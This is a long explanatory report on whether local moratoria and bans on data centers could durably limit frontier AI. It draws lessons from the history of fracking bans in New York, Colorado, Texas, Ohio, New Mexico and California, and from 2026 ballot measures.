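# Can local resistance to data centers become a lasting limit on AI? The evidence from fracking bans

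## What the question is and the terms it needs

Over the past two years, towns and counties across the United States have paused, capped or banned the construction of data centers, the large computing sites that run artificial intelligence (AI). In *Moratorium Nation* (2026), the legal researcher Michael Bommarito counted 222 local pauses on new infrastructure by April 2026, most of them on data centers. The reasons are usually local, such as noise, water and electricity bills. Some campaigners also hope that if enough places refuse to host the sites, AI companies will run short of computing and the strongest systems will improve more slowly. A similar idea has reached Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt new data center construction until Congress passes laws protecting the public from the dangers of AI, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop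 Permanent Regulation*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

Most local restrictions on data centers are too recent for us to know whether they will last. The fight over fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, is older, and much of it is settled. Local governments also passed fracking bans while that industry was growing fast. Courts upheld some of those bans and struck down others, state legislatures overrode some, and in a few states local opposition led to statewide laws against fracking.

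### Fracking and its neighbors

Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, gets oil and gas out of rock too tight for them to flow through on their own. Crews pump fluid, usually water with sand and chemicals in it, down a well at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. The sand props the cracks open, and oil or gas flows to the well and up to the surface. The technique dates from the late 1940s. Its use boomed around 2000, when drillers combined it with directional drilling, in which the drill turns underground and runs along the layer of rock, so that a single well reaches far more of it. This history comes from *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's study of the effects on drinking water.

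Shale gas drilling first succeeded on a large scale in the Barnett Shale in north central Texas. By 2006 that success, high gas prices and better technology had sent drillers to other shale formations. National shale gas output grew by an average of 48 percent a year from 2006 to 2010, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2011* (2011). Several of the formations lie under suburbs and settled countryside, so by about 2008 companies were drilling near many people who had never lived close to a well. Johnson County, south of Fort Worth, had fewer than 20 oil and gas wells in 2000. By 2013 it had more than 3,900, and 99.5 percent of its 150,000 residents lived within a mile of one, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis relayed by Common Dreams (2013).

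Neighbors worried most about their water. The EPA found that spills, faulty wells and badly handled wastewater had in some cases contaminated drinking water, with effects ranging from temporary changes in quality to unusable private wells. It could not estimate how often this happened nationally because the data had too many gaps. Residents also complained of air pollution and earthquakes, which the EPA study did not cover. In rural New York, people objected partly to industry itself. Towns argued that drilling would permanently damage the small-town character they had worked to preserve, and the state's highest court accepted that reason, the ABA Journal reported.

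### What a data center does for AI

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers, storage equipment and the machinery that cools them. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government in New York, describes data centers as the backbone of the internet. Many of them have nothing to do with AI. Those that do are used for training and serving. *Training* means creating a model by running a vast number of calculations over a large body of data. *Serving* means running the finished model each time somebody uses it. *Compute* is the computing capacity that both use. *Frontier AI scaling* means making the strongest AI models stronger by training them with more compute.

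Local rules do not usually distinguish between kinds of computing. Fairfax County, Virginia, for example, defines a data center as a facility whose computers store and process data for users elsewhere, whatever the data's purpose. A county that blocks data centers therefore blocks a bank's backup site as well as an AI company's training cluster.

A data center's size is usually measured by its power draw, in megawatts. One megawatt would supply very roughly 800 average American homes. Power draw tracks computing more closely than floor area does, because every chip needs electricity to calculate and more to carry away the heat, while two buildings of the same size can hold very different amounts of computing. Utilities also need the figure to work out whether they can serve a site. A *hyperscale data center* is a very large one, and Bommarito puts the line at about 20 megawatts and 100,000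 square feet. New York's legislature also chose 20 megawatts when it passed a one-year statewide pause in June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign that bill, and in July she ordered a narrower pause that starts at 50 megawatts.

Neighbors of data centers complain about noise. The American Planning Association's *Managing AI Build-Out in a Winner-Take-Most World* explains that cooling equipment can give off a low, nearly constant hum. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* also lists higher electricity rates, water use for cooling (thousands of gallons a day at most sites), air pollution and light at night.

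### Who decides on a site

Several levels of government have a say, and a refusal at one of them can be enough to stop a project.

A developer usually has to go through the town or county first. Most local governments have broad power over what can be built on private land, and they use it through zoning, the rules that set which uses are allowed in each district. Zoning may allow data centers "by right", which means a developer needs little more than a building permit, or it may require a special permit, which officials can refuse after a hearing.

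States grant local governments their zoning power and can take it back. A state can also act directly, as Hochul's order does by suspending certain state environmental permits that a large site needs.

Electricity regulators are a third authority. State utility commissions set the rates and terms on which utilities sell power, and in some states an energy commission decides where very large users may connect to the grid. These decisions can matter as much as zoning. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, but the state has halted new data center connections to its grid pending an audit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

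The federal government has little control over where data centers are built. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power sales and transmission between states, and in June 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. States kept authority over the siting and construction of those users' facilities, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) noted. President Trump's 2025 executive order speeds up federal permits and opens federal land to data centers, but it does not override local zoning. Congress could go further. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) cites the 1996 Telecommunications Act, which limited local zoning, as a precedent.

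### The legal terms

A *moratorium* is a temporary halt on permits or construction, usually while officials study a problem or write rules for it. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted one in July 2025 that stopped data center applications for 100 days. Bommarito adds that a proper moratorium has to serve an active planning process, and is otherwise only an arbitrary freeze. A *ban* is a prohibition with no end date, such as the one that 88 percent of voters approved in Monterey Park, California. A *restriction* is any state or local limit, including moratoria, bans, size caps and zoning rules. Groton, Connecticut, caps data centers at 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide for campaigners. That is about an eighth of the minimum floor area for Bommarito's hyperscale class.

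Whether a locality may pass any of these depends on its state. Under *home rule*, a locality may act unless the state forbids it. Under *Dillon's Rule*, it may act only where the state has allowed it. New York has home rule, and in 2014 its highest court held in *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden* that towns could use zoning to ban fracking, because the state's oil and gas law did not take that power away. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, and Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, has concluded that it has no authority to impose a blanket moratorium. It made data centers apply for special approval instead. About 31 states apply Dillon's Rule in some form, by Bommarito's count, and many mix the two. In Michigan, for example, cities have home rule and townships do not.

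*Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law cancels or blocks a lower government's rules. In 2025, for example, West Virginia's legislature barred counties and cities from enforcing any local law on data centers. Home rule does not protect local governments from such a statute.

A developer may also have *vested rights*, which entitle it to finish a project under the rules in force at its approval, even if the locality later changes them. States differ on when these rights begin, and in some a complete application is enough. In North Carolina, the company ECO TIP West has sued Chatham County on this ground, arguing that it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the site's zoning allowed the use by right.

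A restriction is *durable* if it is still in force after at least one of three tests: its first expiry date, a court challenge or a change of government. The Dryden ban became durable when the court upheld it. A one-year moratorium that is in its fourth month and has not been challenged is not yet durable, though it has not failed any test. Pauses that officials keep renewing meet this definition easily. DeKalb County extended its 100-day moratorium twice, to June 2026, and it became durable at the first renewal, though each further extension makes a moratorium harder to defend in court.

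Durability alone doesn't show whether a pause ends in new rules or a ban. Social Circle, Georgia, paused data centers for 90 days in September 2025, extended the pause once, and replaced it in January 2026 with a requirement for a special permit. Monterey Park began with a 45-day pause and then adopted its ban. Both cities used the time to settle on a permanent policy, but a developer can still build in Social Circle, on the city's conditions, and cannot build in Monterey Park. New rules mostly change a project's cost and appearance, while a ban makes the site unavailable. A rule can amount to a ban if, for example, it requires so much empty land around every building that no plot in town is large enough.

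*Displacement* means that a developer refused in one place builds the project somewhere else instead of cancelling it, as when a company turned away by one Georgia county buys land in the next.

### Six steps from an ordinance to a limit on AI

For local opposition to become a lasting limit on frontier AI, six things have to happen:

1. A local government passes a restriction.
2. The restriction survives challenge, whether from a developer in court or from a state legislature that wants to preempt it.
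3. Restrictions spread until they cover a whole state, through a statewide law or through enough separate local ones.
4. They last, past their expiry dates and past the officials who voted for them.
5. They reduce the total amount of construction, so that displacement does not make up the loss.
6. The lost construction slows the training of the strongest models.

The chain fails if any one step fails. A county ban can last for decades without affecting the national total if developers build across the county line. The total could also fall without affecting frontier AI if companies gave training priority at the sites they had, at the expense of other uses. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would have a little better than an even chance. At 70 percent each, it would have about a 12 percent chance. These percentages are illustrations,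 not estimates, but they show why success at the first step, where campaigns against data centers have done best, is weak evidence of success at the sixth.

Fracking is a useful guide to the early steps because both industries expose neighbors to noise, traffic and worries about water, while many of the jobs end when the construction or drilling does. The politics look alike too. Hernandez-Arthur (2026), in *Data center communicators should study the fracking wars*, notes that Denton, Texas, voted for a fracking ban in 2014 with the support of precincts that also backed the Republican Greg Abbott for governor.

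The main difference between fracking and data centers affects the fifth step. Gas can only be extracted where it lies, so a state that bans fracking keeps the gas beneath it in the ground for as long as the ban lasts. A data center needs land, power and a network connection, which more than one place can supply. The sixth step has no counterpart in fracking, so the evidence for it has to come from AI.

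## How local opposition becomes a restriction

Residents who object to a gas well or a data center usually begin by going to a public meeting and asking their town board or county commission to stop it. The decision depends partly on how many neighbors come to argue the other side. The best evidence on this comes from New York, where towns argued over fracking for several years before the state banned it.

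### Where New York towns banned fracking

Gas companies were leasing land in New York by 2007, mostly along the Pennsylvania border. In 2008 the governor ordered a new environmental review, which held up drilling. Observers expected the review to take about a year, but it took six, and the state banned fracking at the end of it, in December 2014. The delay gave local governments time to act against wells that companies had not yet drilled.

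Dokshin (2017), in *Fuel for Debate*, a dissertation whose first study also appeared in the *American Sociological Review* in 2016, followed all 994 of the state's towns and cities from March 2010 to July 2013. During that period, 164 of them passed zoning ordinances that banned or paused fracking. Dokshin measured each town's distance from the nearest of 92 wells that companies had applied to drill. Only 3 of the 65 towns within ten miles passed such an ordinance, or 4.6 percent compared with 16.5 percent statewide, even though they stood to face the most noise, traffic and risk to their water. After adjusting for differences such as population, education and voting, Dokshin found that adoption peaked about 40 miles from a proposed well and then fell.

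The likely reason is that landowners near the proposed wells could expect lease payments and royalties. Many had formed coalitions to bargain with the gas companies, and towns in counties with such a coalition adopted restrictions at about half the rate of similar towns elsewhere. Fear of pollution was much more widespread than the prospect of income. Towns above both of the state's gas-bearing shales passed restrictions at more than twelve times the rate of towns above neither. Most of that rock would never have produced gas, but few residents knew this. The coalition measure is crude because it records only whether a county had one, not how many landowners stood to earn money or how much.

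Dokshin also checked whether people near the wells just didn't object, using the group FracTracker's list of 245 places where residents had lobbied for a ban. Within about 40 miles of a proposed well, distance didn't affect whether a campaign started, but the campaigns closest to the wells lost more often. In one town 15 miles from the nearest proposed well, where gas companies held leases on more than 40 percent of the land, 95 residents spoke at four hearings, and 21 of them opposed the ban. The median supporter of fracking owned 86.8 acres, and the median opponent owned 2.6.

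That town passed its ban, but few towns so close to the wells did. New York's local bans mostly covered land that no company was trying to drill, and would probably have kept little gas in the ground on their own. Denton, Texas, which sits on top of the Barnett Shale, was an exception. Its voters banned fracking, but the ban was short-lived.

### How fracking bans spread

New York towns also copied each other. Dokshin estimates that each additional restriction in a county raised the rate of adoption among the remaining towns by 12 percent. Town boards worried that gas companies would sue them. Officials could learn the legal argument for a ban from a neighboring town that had already passed one, and they felt safer if they weren't acting alone.

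Party politics mattered more as time went on. In March 2010, towns with more Green Party voters were quicker to adopt restrictions, but within a year that difference had faded. The Democratic vote made no difference at first, but by July 2013 a town whose Democratic vote was about 12 points higher than another's was adopting restrictions at more than twice the rate. In between, fracking had become a national controversy. The *New York Times* published 22 articles mentioning it before 2010 and nearly 40 a month in 2012. The Sierra Club, which had endorsed shale gas as an alternative to coal, came out against fracking that year. Some Democratic towns with no shale beneath them passed bans, while in the rural town of Covert, supporters of drilling sent every household a postcard warning, "Liberals are coming to Covert!" The figures could also mean that Republican towns grew less willing to pass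 bans, and Dokshin could not separate the two explanations statistically.

Part of the national attention came from *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary by Josh Fox in which people living near gas wells set fire to their tap water. *No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015) tested whether showing the film helped local campaigns. The study tracked 3,322 municipalities in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia daily from July 2010 to May 2013. It used a list of screenings from Fox, a calendar of anti-fracking events from an activist website, and a list of local bans from the campaign group Food & Water Watch.

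Places within five miles of a screening held more anti-fracking events over the next two months. The effect was weaker over four months and did not last much longer. Places were more likely to pass a moratorium if they had more events or were close to others that had already passed one. Once the researchers accounted for the events, the screenings had no clear effect of their own on whether a moratorium passed. The film seems to have helped by getting people to organize. But activists chose where to show it, and may have picked places that were ready to organize anyway. The researchers still found the two-month effect when they compared similar towns with and without screenings, but they could match towns only on characteristics in their data.

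The total number of nonprofits in a town predicted both events and moratoria, while the number of environmental groups predicted neither. Most organizations that fought fracking were new coalitions of people who already knew each other from other local groups, which may explain why general civic life mattered more than environmentalism.

### When local governments restrict data centers

Local groups have also done much of the organizing against data centers. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the current movement to that fight. In northern Florida, Jamil Davis of the group Black Voters Matter told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door.

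Online, opponents complain about how companies choose sites as well as about what they build. For *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), Koyama, Chen and Saxena used an AI model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers, along with their comments. Of the opposing arguments, 43 percent were about the use of water, power and other resources, and 34 percent were about secrecy and disputes over siting. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1. That ratio probably overstates the opposition, because the sorting rules counted a news report of a rejected project as a post against data centers.

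The fullest study of when local governments act is *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026), which matched 2,191 data center projects to the restrictions in Bommarito's inventory, covering every American county from January 2017 to October 2026. Local governments in 445 counties, about 14 percent of the total, had adopted 603 restrictions, of which 534 came in 2026, 58 in 2025 and only 11 earlier. Some of the jump may come from better record-keeping, since the inventory's systematic search ran only from May to July 2026. Its compilers also flagged 234 of the 603 records for another check of the source. The county total includes any county where at least one city or township has acted, even if developers can still build everywhere else in the county.

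In 256 of the 445 counties, Miklian found no record of any data center project. Another 147 already had a project on record when they first acted, 9 got their first project afterward, and for the other 33 the order is unclear. Many local governments therefore acted before a developer had named a site. Counties with a recorded project were still more likely to act. About 27 percent of them adopted a restriction, compared with 10 percent of the others. Counties without projects account for most of the restrictions only because there are far more of them.

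The pattern in New York was nearly the reverse. The towns the gas industry most wanted were the least likely to refuse it. A gas company leases land from many owners, who then have a reason to defend it at the hearing. A data center developer may need only one site. It offers the town tax revenue but pays few of the neighbors directly, and Miklian argues that threatening to build elsewhere does little to sway residents who want the project to go elsewhere. The comparison is rough, though, because counties with projects are probably larger on average, with more local governments that could each put the county on the list.

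Counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction soon after their first project announcement. In an ordinary month, about one county in a thousand did so. In the month of the announcement and the five months after it, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher, which adds up to roughly one county in ten over the half year. The increase was 0.38 points in the following six months, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.49 points after the first year.

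A council can refuse a project before it grants permits. Afterward the developer may have vested rights, and the argument shifts to noise limits, traffic and money. Residents therefore have a better chance of stopping a project if they hear about it early, but companies often negotiate with officials in private before they announce anything. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents learned that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. They pressed for a pause, and the council adopted it.

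Local newspapers and broadcasters help people find out about projects in time. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had reported on it in 60 percent of counties with at least three local outlets, compared with 40 percent of counties with fewer. Residents had organized in 22 of the 95 counties where the press had covered the project and in 9 of the 96 where it had not. Yet over the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted restrictions, compared with 10 of 82 without. Press coverage may bring people to hearings without making a restriction more likely.

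### Whether data center restrictions spread the same way

Waterloo acted seven weeks after Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County, also in Iowa, had paused data center applications. Waterloo looks like it copied Linn County, but one case can't establish that. Miklian tested nationally whether a county became more likely to act in the three months after another county did, when the same opposition group was active in both.

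Of the 54 county-months (one county observed for one month) that followed action by a neighboring county with a shared group, 5 ended in a first restriction. That is about 9 percent, compared with an ordinary rate of about 0.1 percent. But nearly all of this happened in 2026, when counties were adopting restrictions everywhere. When Miklian compared counties in the same state and month, the estimated increase in the monthly chance of a first restriction was 5.76 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.22 to 12.73. For counties that shared a group but no border, it was 1.41 points, with an interval from −0.15 to 2.97.

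Both intervals include zero, and Miklian calls the test for neighboring counties inconclusive, although the paper's abstract describes a strong spillover effect. The data on groups are also weak. Checkers looked at 100 records from the tracker Miklian used and found that the source fully supported the named group in only 7. Spread through shared groups is still plausible, and a better measure might find it, but the evidence is much weaker than for New York's fracking bans.

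Monterey Park's organizers hoped other cities would copy their ban, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026). Voters in neighboring Alhambra have since taken the restrictive side on a measure of their own.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

Residents can also bypass the council and put the question to voters. By September, voters in eight states had 38 local measures on data centers to decide during 2026, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). Citizens had put 31 of them on the ballot by petition, and local governments had referred the other seven. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents gathered 425 signatures for each of two referendums on bonds for a data center that their council had approved in July.

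Most of the year's votes took place on November 3, and the restrictive side won nearly all of them. Totals vary by source. Miklian counts 42 questions, all with restrictive results. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, a tracker from the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies, counts 40 restrictive results out of 41. *Fortune* counted 45 measures, all but one with restrictive results, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The election-tracking nonprofit Ballotpedia counts 46 out of 47, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, but that count covers the start of the year through November 13. Its total matches Montminy's 41 plus six earlier votes, all of which went against data centers.

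The exception in the press counts is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Its voters rejected, 325 to 105, a rule requiring an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The rule would not have affected the data center already planned there, and the mayor, who opposed it, denied that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. Residents who had pushed for the rule blamed its defeat on a campaign against it (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*). Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centers, which probably explains why Harwood is missing from the 42.

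Harwood accounts for only part of the gap. Montminy's list covers ten states and Miklian's eight, so each must include measures that the other leaves out. Compilers also have to decide whether to count general rules that grew out of a data center dispute. Ballotpedia's list, for example, includes a measure in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that requires a public vote on tax districts above $10 million. The choice makes little difference to the overall result, since the industry won at most one vote in any of the counts.

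Of Miklian's 42 ballot questions, 32 were binding and 10 were advisory, which officials may ignore. All 26 binding questions that proposed bans, moratoria or conditions on developers passed. The other six binding questions asked voters to approve a particular project or arrangement, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, and all failed. The restrictive side won between 60.1 and 88.3 percent of the vote, with a median of 77.2 percent.

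Republican places voted much as Democratic ones did. Miklian matched 38 of the 39 jurisdictions to their 2024 presidential vote, and 29 of them had voted for Trump. Those 29 held 32 of the 41 matched ballot questions, or 78 percent. In Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77.0 percent of the two-party vote, 79.7 percent of voters took the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7 percent, 82.4 percent did. The Republican majority among these places partly reflects where the measures were, since Ohio had 20 of the 38 on Byrne's September list. The votes also took place where people had cared enough to organize a petition, so they are good evidence that opponents win in such places but weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

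### Polls on data centers and fracking

Public opinion is less settled nationally. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, which Koyama and colleagues cite, 30 percent of Americans thought data centers made life worse for people living nearby, and 6 percent thought they made it better. The split was 39 percent to 4 percent on the environment and 38 percent to 6 percent on home energy costs. On each question, more than half of the respondents chose neither side.

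Polls about data centers in respondents' own communities have found more support. Fortune (2025) reported a September 2025 poll in which 44 percent of Americans would welcome a data center nearby. In another 2025 survey, by the cooling-equipment maker Airedale by Modine, 45 percent expected data centers to be good for their community and 19 percent expected them to be bad. Airedale has an interest in the result, and both polls came before the surge of restrictions in 2026. Still, the gap between these figures and the 77 percent median in November suggests that many people form a view only when a project is proposed near them or when opponents canvass them.

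Opinion on fracking also took time to form. In 2008, large majorities of both parties in New York's legislature voted to ease permitting for shale gas wells, with little public notice. Surveys of Pennsylvania residents in 2009 and 2012 found opinion growing more polarized as people learned about the industry, and polls after 2012 found a wide partisan gap, with liberals against fracking and conservatives for it, according to the research that Dokshin reviews. Data centers have not yet divided voters that way. President Trump's administration has made AI infrastructure a priority, but Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley have criticized the pace of construction. New York's fracking bans had no Democratic lean in early 2010 but a strong one three years later. If data centers followed the same course, campaigns would become harder to win in Republican towns, which held most of November's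 votes.

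## How states overrode local fracking bans

Denton's voters approved their fracking ban on November 4, 2014, with 59 percent in favor. The next morning the Texas General Land Office, which manages the state's mineral rights, sued to overturn it, and the state's oil and gas trade association filed a second suit the same day. No judge ruled on either suit. *Bringing a Gun to a Knife Fight* (2016), a student comment in the *Houston Law Review*, recounts that the legislature passed a law forbidding such bans and that the city council repealed Denton's in June 2015.

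Opponents of a local ban can argue in court that state law already overrides it, or ask the legislature to pass a law that does. Judges struck down local rules in Colorado, Ohio, New Mexico and California, and sided with towns in New York and Pennsylvania. Colorado and California later passed laws that restored some of the power localities had lost in court. The results depended mostly on the wording of each state's oil and gas statute and on how much its legislature wanted the industry.

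### How a court decides preemption

Courts recognize three forms of preemption. Among the fracking cases, the fullest definitions are in *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016), in which the Colorado Supreme Court struck down a ban in a city north of Denver.

*Express preemption* applies when the legislature explicitly bars local governments from regulating a subject. Ohio's hazardous waste law, for instance, prohibits local governments from requiring extra zoning approval for a waste facility.

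*Implied preemption* applies when a statute does not expressly forbid local rules, but its language, scope and purpose show that legislators meant the state to control the whole subject. Texas lawyers call one form of this field preemption. State regulation of some parts of an industry does not prove that intent.

*Operational conflict* arises when state law leaves room for local rules, but a particular rule would defeat what the state is trying to do. Colorado courts ask whether the local rule would "materially impede or destroy a state interest". A rule that forbids what state law authorizes always fails this test. For example, the court struck down the city of Black Hawk's ban on bicycles on some of its streets because state law allowed such bans only where cyclists had a suitable path alongside.

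Not every state defines a conflict so broadly. The Houston comment describes a Texas test under which state and local law conflict when a company cannot obey both. On a literal reading, a driller with a state permit could obey both state law and a city's fracking ban by not fracking. That would make a ban easier to defend than it was in Colorado.

Home rule also gives cities some protection, but in Colorado a home-rule city's ordinance overrides a state statute only on matters of purely local concern, such as whether city employees must live in the city. If the state also has an interest, state law prevails in any conflict. To classify a matter, judges consider whether the state needs uniform rules, whether the ordinance affects people outside the city, who has traditionally regulated the subject, and whether the state constitution assigns it to state or local government. The court found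 fracking to be a matter of mixed state and local concern because cities have long controlled land use, but underground pools of oil and gas cross city limits.

Whether state law overrides a local ban is a question of law, which judges answer mainly by comparing the texts of the local and state rules. Evidence about harm matters little. Supporters of Longmont's ban argued that the courts needed to hold a trial on whether companies could frack safely in the city. The court replied that the ban would conflict with state law even if its supporters were right about the facts.

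### Bans and rules that fell in court

Longmont's voters had added the ban to their city charter in November 2012. The Colorado Oil and Gas Association, the state's drilling regulator and a local operator sued. The court found no express preemption, and it rejected implied preemption because legislators had repeatedly acknowledged local power over land use. But it struck down the ban for operational conflict with state law. Colorado's Oil and Gas Conservation Act was meant to let each pool produce up to its "maximum efficient rate", and the state had written detailed rules for fracking, from the chemicals in the fluid to the siting of waste pits. Under Longmont's ban, a company could follow all of those rules and still not be allowed to frack. Since operators fracked virtually every well in Colorado, the ban came close to forbidding new production.

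The court also counted the risk of copycat bans against Longmont, reasoning that enough of them could amount to a statewide ban that no legislature had passed. New York's towns had felt safer when their neighbors acted too, but in Colorado the prospect of more bans strengthened the state's case against Longmont's.

The trial judge ruled against Longmont's ban in July 2014 but suspended the order during the appeal, so the ban stayed in force until the supreme court's decision in May 2016. The court also rejected a fallback argument that the state constitution's guarantee of inalienable rights protected the ban, observing that this reasoning would prevent the state from ever preempting a local rule that touched on safety, property or happiness.

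Fort Collins had chosen a pause, which its lawyers thought would be easier to defend than a ban. In November 2013, its voters approved a five-year moratorium on fracking so that the city could study the effects on health and property values. In *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016), decided on the same day as Longmont's case, the Colorado Supreme Court treated the moratorium as a prohibition. The court contrasted it with Central City's ten-month pause on new gaming development, which had preserved the status quo while officials decided what to do, whereas Fort Collins had stopped a practice already standard across the state. The court also cited a New Jersey case in which a federal judge found a one-year moratorium preempted, and a Colorado statute that limits some county moratoria to six months. It did not say whether a much shorter fracking pause would be legal.

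Ohio's leading case was about local permit rules, not a ban. In 2011 Beck Energy obtained a state permit, with 67 conditions attached, to drill a conventional well in Munroe Falls, a small city near Akron. The city ordered the company to stop because it had not met local requirements, including a zoning certificate, an $800 fee, a $2,000 bond and a public hearing at least three weeks before drilling. The city had passed these rules between 1980 and 1995, before a 2004 state law gave the state "sole and exclusive authority" over the permitting, location and spacing of wells.

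In *State ex rel. Morrison v. Beck Energy Corp* (2015), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 against the city of Munroe Falls. Justice Judith French's lead opinion treated the city's rules as double licensing because they forbade what the state had licensed. Ohio courts had already refused to let cities do that with beer sellers and mobile-home parks. But the ruling covered only the five ordinances at issue. Two of the four justices in the majority wrote separately that the court had not decided whether a city could use ordinary zoning to keep wells out of certain districts. The three dissenters thought that even Munroe Falls's rules could coexist with state law, so five of the seven justices either accepted local zoning of wells or regarded the question as open. Jones Day's *Ohio Supreme Court Strikes Down a Municipality's Efforts to Regulate Oil* (2015), a law firm's note for clients, also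 concluded that more traditional zoning might survive.

Mora County, New Mexico, which has fewer than 5,000 people, passed the most ambitious ban. Its commissioners voted two to one in April 2013 to prohibit oil and gas extraction and to strip companies that violated the ordinance of their First and Fifth Amendment rights. SWEPI, a Shell subsidiary, sued in federal court, and Judge James Browning struck the ordinance down in January 2015. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *SWEPI, LP v. Mora County, New Mexico* (2015), the ordinance violated the Supremacy Clause, which puts the federal Constitution above local law, because a county cannot cancel constitutional rights.

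A more carefully written ban would probably have failed too. Browning also found that Mora's ban conflicted with New Mexico's oil and gas act, because it wasted oil and gas and ignored the owners' *correlative rights*, meaning each owner's right to a fair share of a common pool. UNM School of Law's *Oil and Gas Law Professor Alex Ritchie Analysis Quoted* (2015) reported that he quoted at length from an article by Ritchie on that point. Similar reasoning defeated Longmont's ban a year later.

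In 2016, 56 percent of voters in Monterey County, California, approved Measure Z, which banned fracking, the disposal of oilfield wastewater underground and the drilling of new wells. Chevron and other producers sued over the wastewater and drilling bans, which threatened oil production that did not depend on fracking. One sentence of state law directs California's oil regulator to let operators use all the recovery methods that the regulator considers suitable. Based on that sentence, the California Supreme Court held in *Chevron U.S.A. v. County of Monterey* (2023) that a county could not forbid some of those methods everywhere within its borders.

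### How Texas lawmakers ended Denton's ban

Denton turned to a ban after a milder rule failed. In January 2013 the city required new wells to be at least 1,200 feet from homes. Later that year an operator began drilling within 600 feet of some houses. The city sued but dropped the case five days later, because the company's permits were older than the rule and gave it vested rights under Texas law. Residents gathered signatures for a ban, the council rejected it by 5 votes to 2, and the question went to the November ballot. Voters approved the ban, although its opponents spent more than $700,000, about ten times as much as its supporters.

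The two lawsuits that followed argued that state law impliedly preempted the ban or conflicted with it. Neither relied on express preemption, because no Texas statute mentioned local fracking bans. Texas courts presume that a home-rule city's ordinances are valid and require "unmistakable clarity" before finding that the legislature has taken away a city's power. Denton therefore had a real chance of winning. The Houston comment infers that legislators doubted that the courts would strike down the ban, since they would otherwise have had less reason to act.

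They acted quickly. Members introduced eleven bills on local drilling rules in the 2015 session. House Bill 40 (HB 40) appeared on March 10, passed the House 125 to 20 in its final vote, and became law on May 18. Under it, a city may not enforce any ordinance that "bans, limits, or otherwise regulates" an oil and gas operation, and the definition of an operation includes fracking. A local rule is legal only if it meets four conditions:

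- It covers only activity above ground, such as traffic, noise or the distance between wells and houses.
- It is commercially reasonable, meaning that a prudent operator could still develop the oil and gas fully and economically.
- It does not effectively prohibit an operation by a prudent operator.
- No other state or federal law preempts it.

An ordinance is presumed commercially reasonable if it has been in force for at least five years and has allowed drilling to continue, though a challenger can prove otherwise. It must still meet the other three conditions, so a 20-year-old rule about underground equipment would be illegal.

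Cities and environmental groups disagreed about how much cities could still regulate under HB 40. The Texas Municipal League, which represents cities, dropped its opposition after it won changes to the bill, and estimated that more than 80 percent of what most cities regulated was safe. The Environmental Defense Fund warned that the law threatened ordinances in more than 300 cities. By late 2016 no company had challenged a city's rules in court under HB 40, and few cities had rewritten theirs. The comment attributes this partly to low oil and gas prices, which had reduced drilling and so the number of disputes.

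### Where local power held

Dryden, New York, kept its ban even though the state's statute looked less favorable to the town than Colorado's did to Longmont. New York's law overrode all local rules "relating to the regulation of the oil, gas and solution mining industries", except those on local roads and property taxes. The town board amended its zoning in August 2011 to exclude drilling, and Norse Energy, which had been leasing land in Dryden, sued a month later. The company was bankrupt by the time the state's highest court heard the case, and a trustee, Mark Wallach, carried on the appeal.

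Judge Victoria Graffeo, writing for a 5 to 2 majority, held that the state alone regulates how companies drill, but towns can use zoning to decide where they may drill. The court had drawn the same distinction in 1987, when it let a town keep gravel mines out of one district under a similar statute. In 1996 it let another town exclude mining from every district. Norse argued that the law's exceptions for roads and taxes made sense only if it otherwise overrode all local rules, including zoning. Graffeo answered that limits on truck traffic and taxes on gas production affect how companies operate, so legislators needed those exceptions even if the law overrode only local rules on operations. She also pointed out that when legislators wanted to override zoning for hazardous waste sites and casinos, they mentioned zoning by name.

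The two dissenters thought the line was artificial. Dryden had banned an entire industry, down to the storage of its equipment, and they saw this as regulating the industry under the pretext of zoning. Colorado's justices reasoned similarly two years later.

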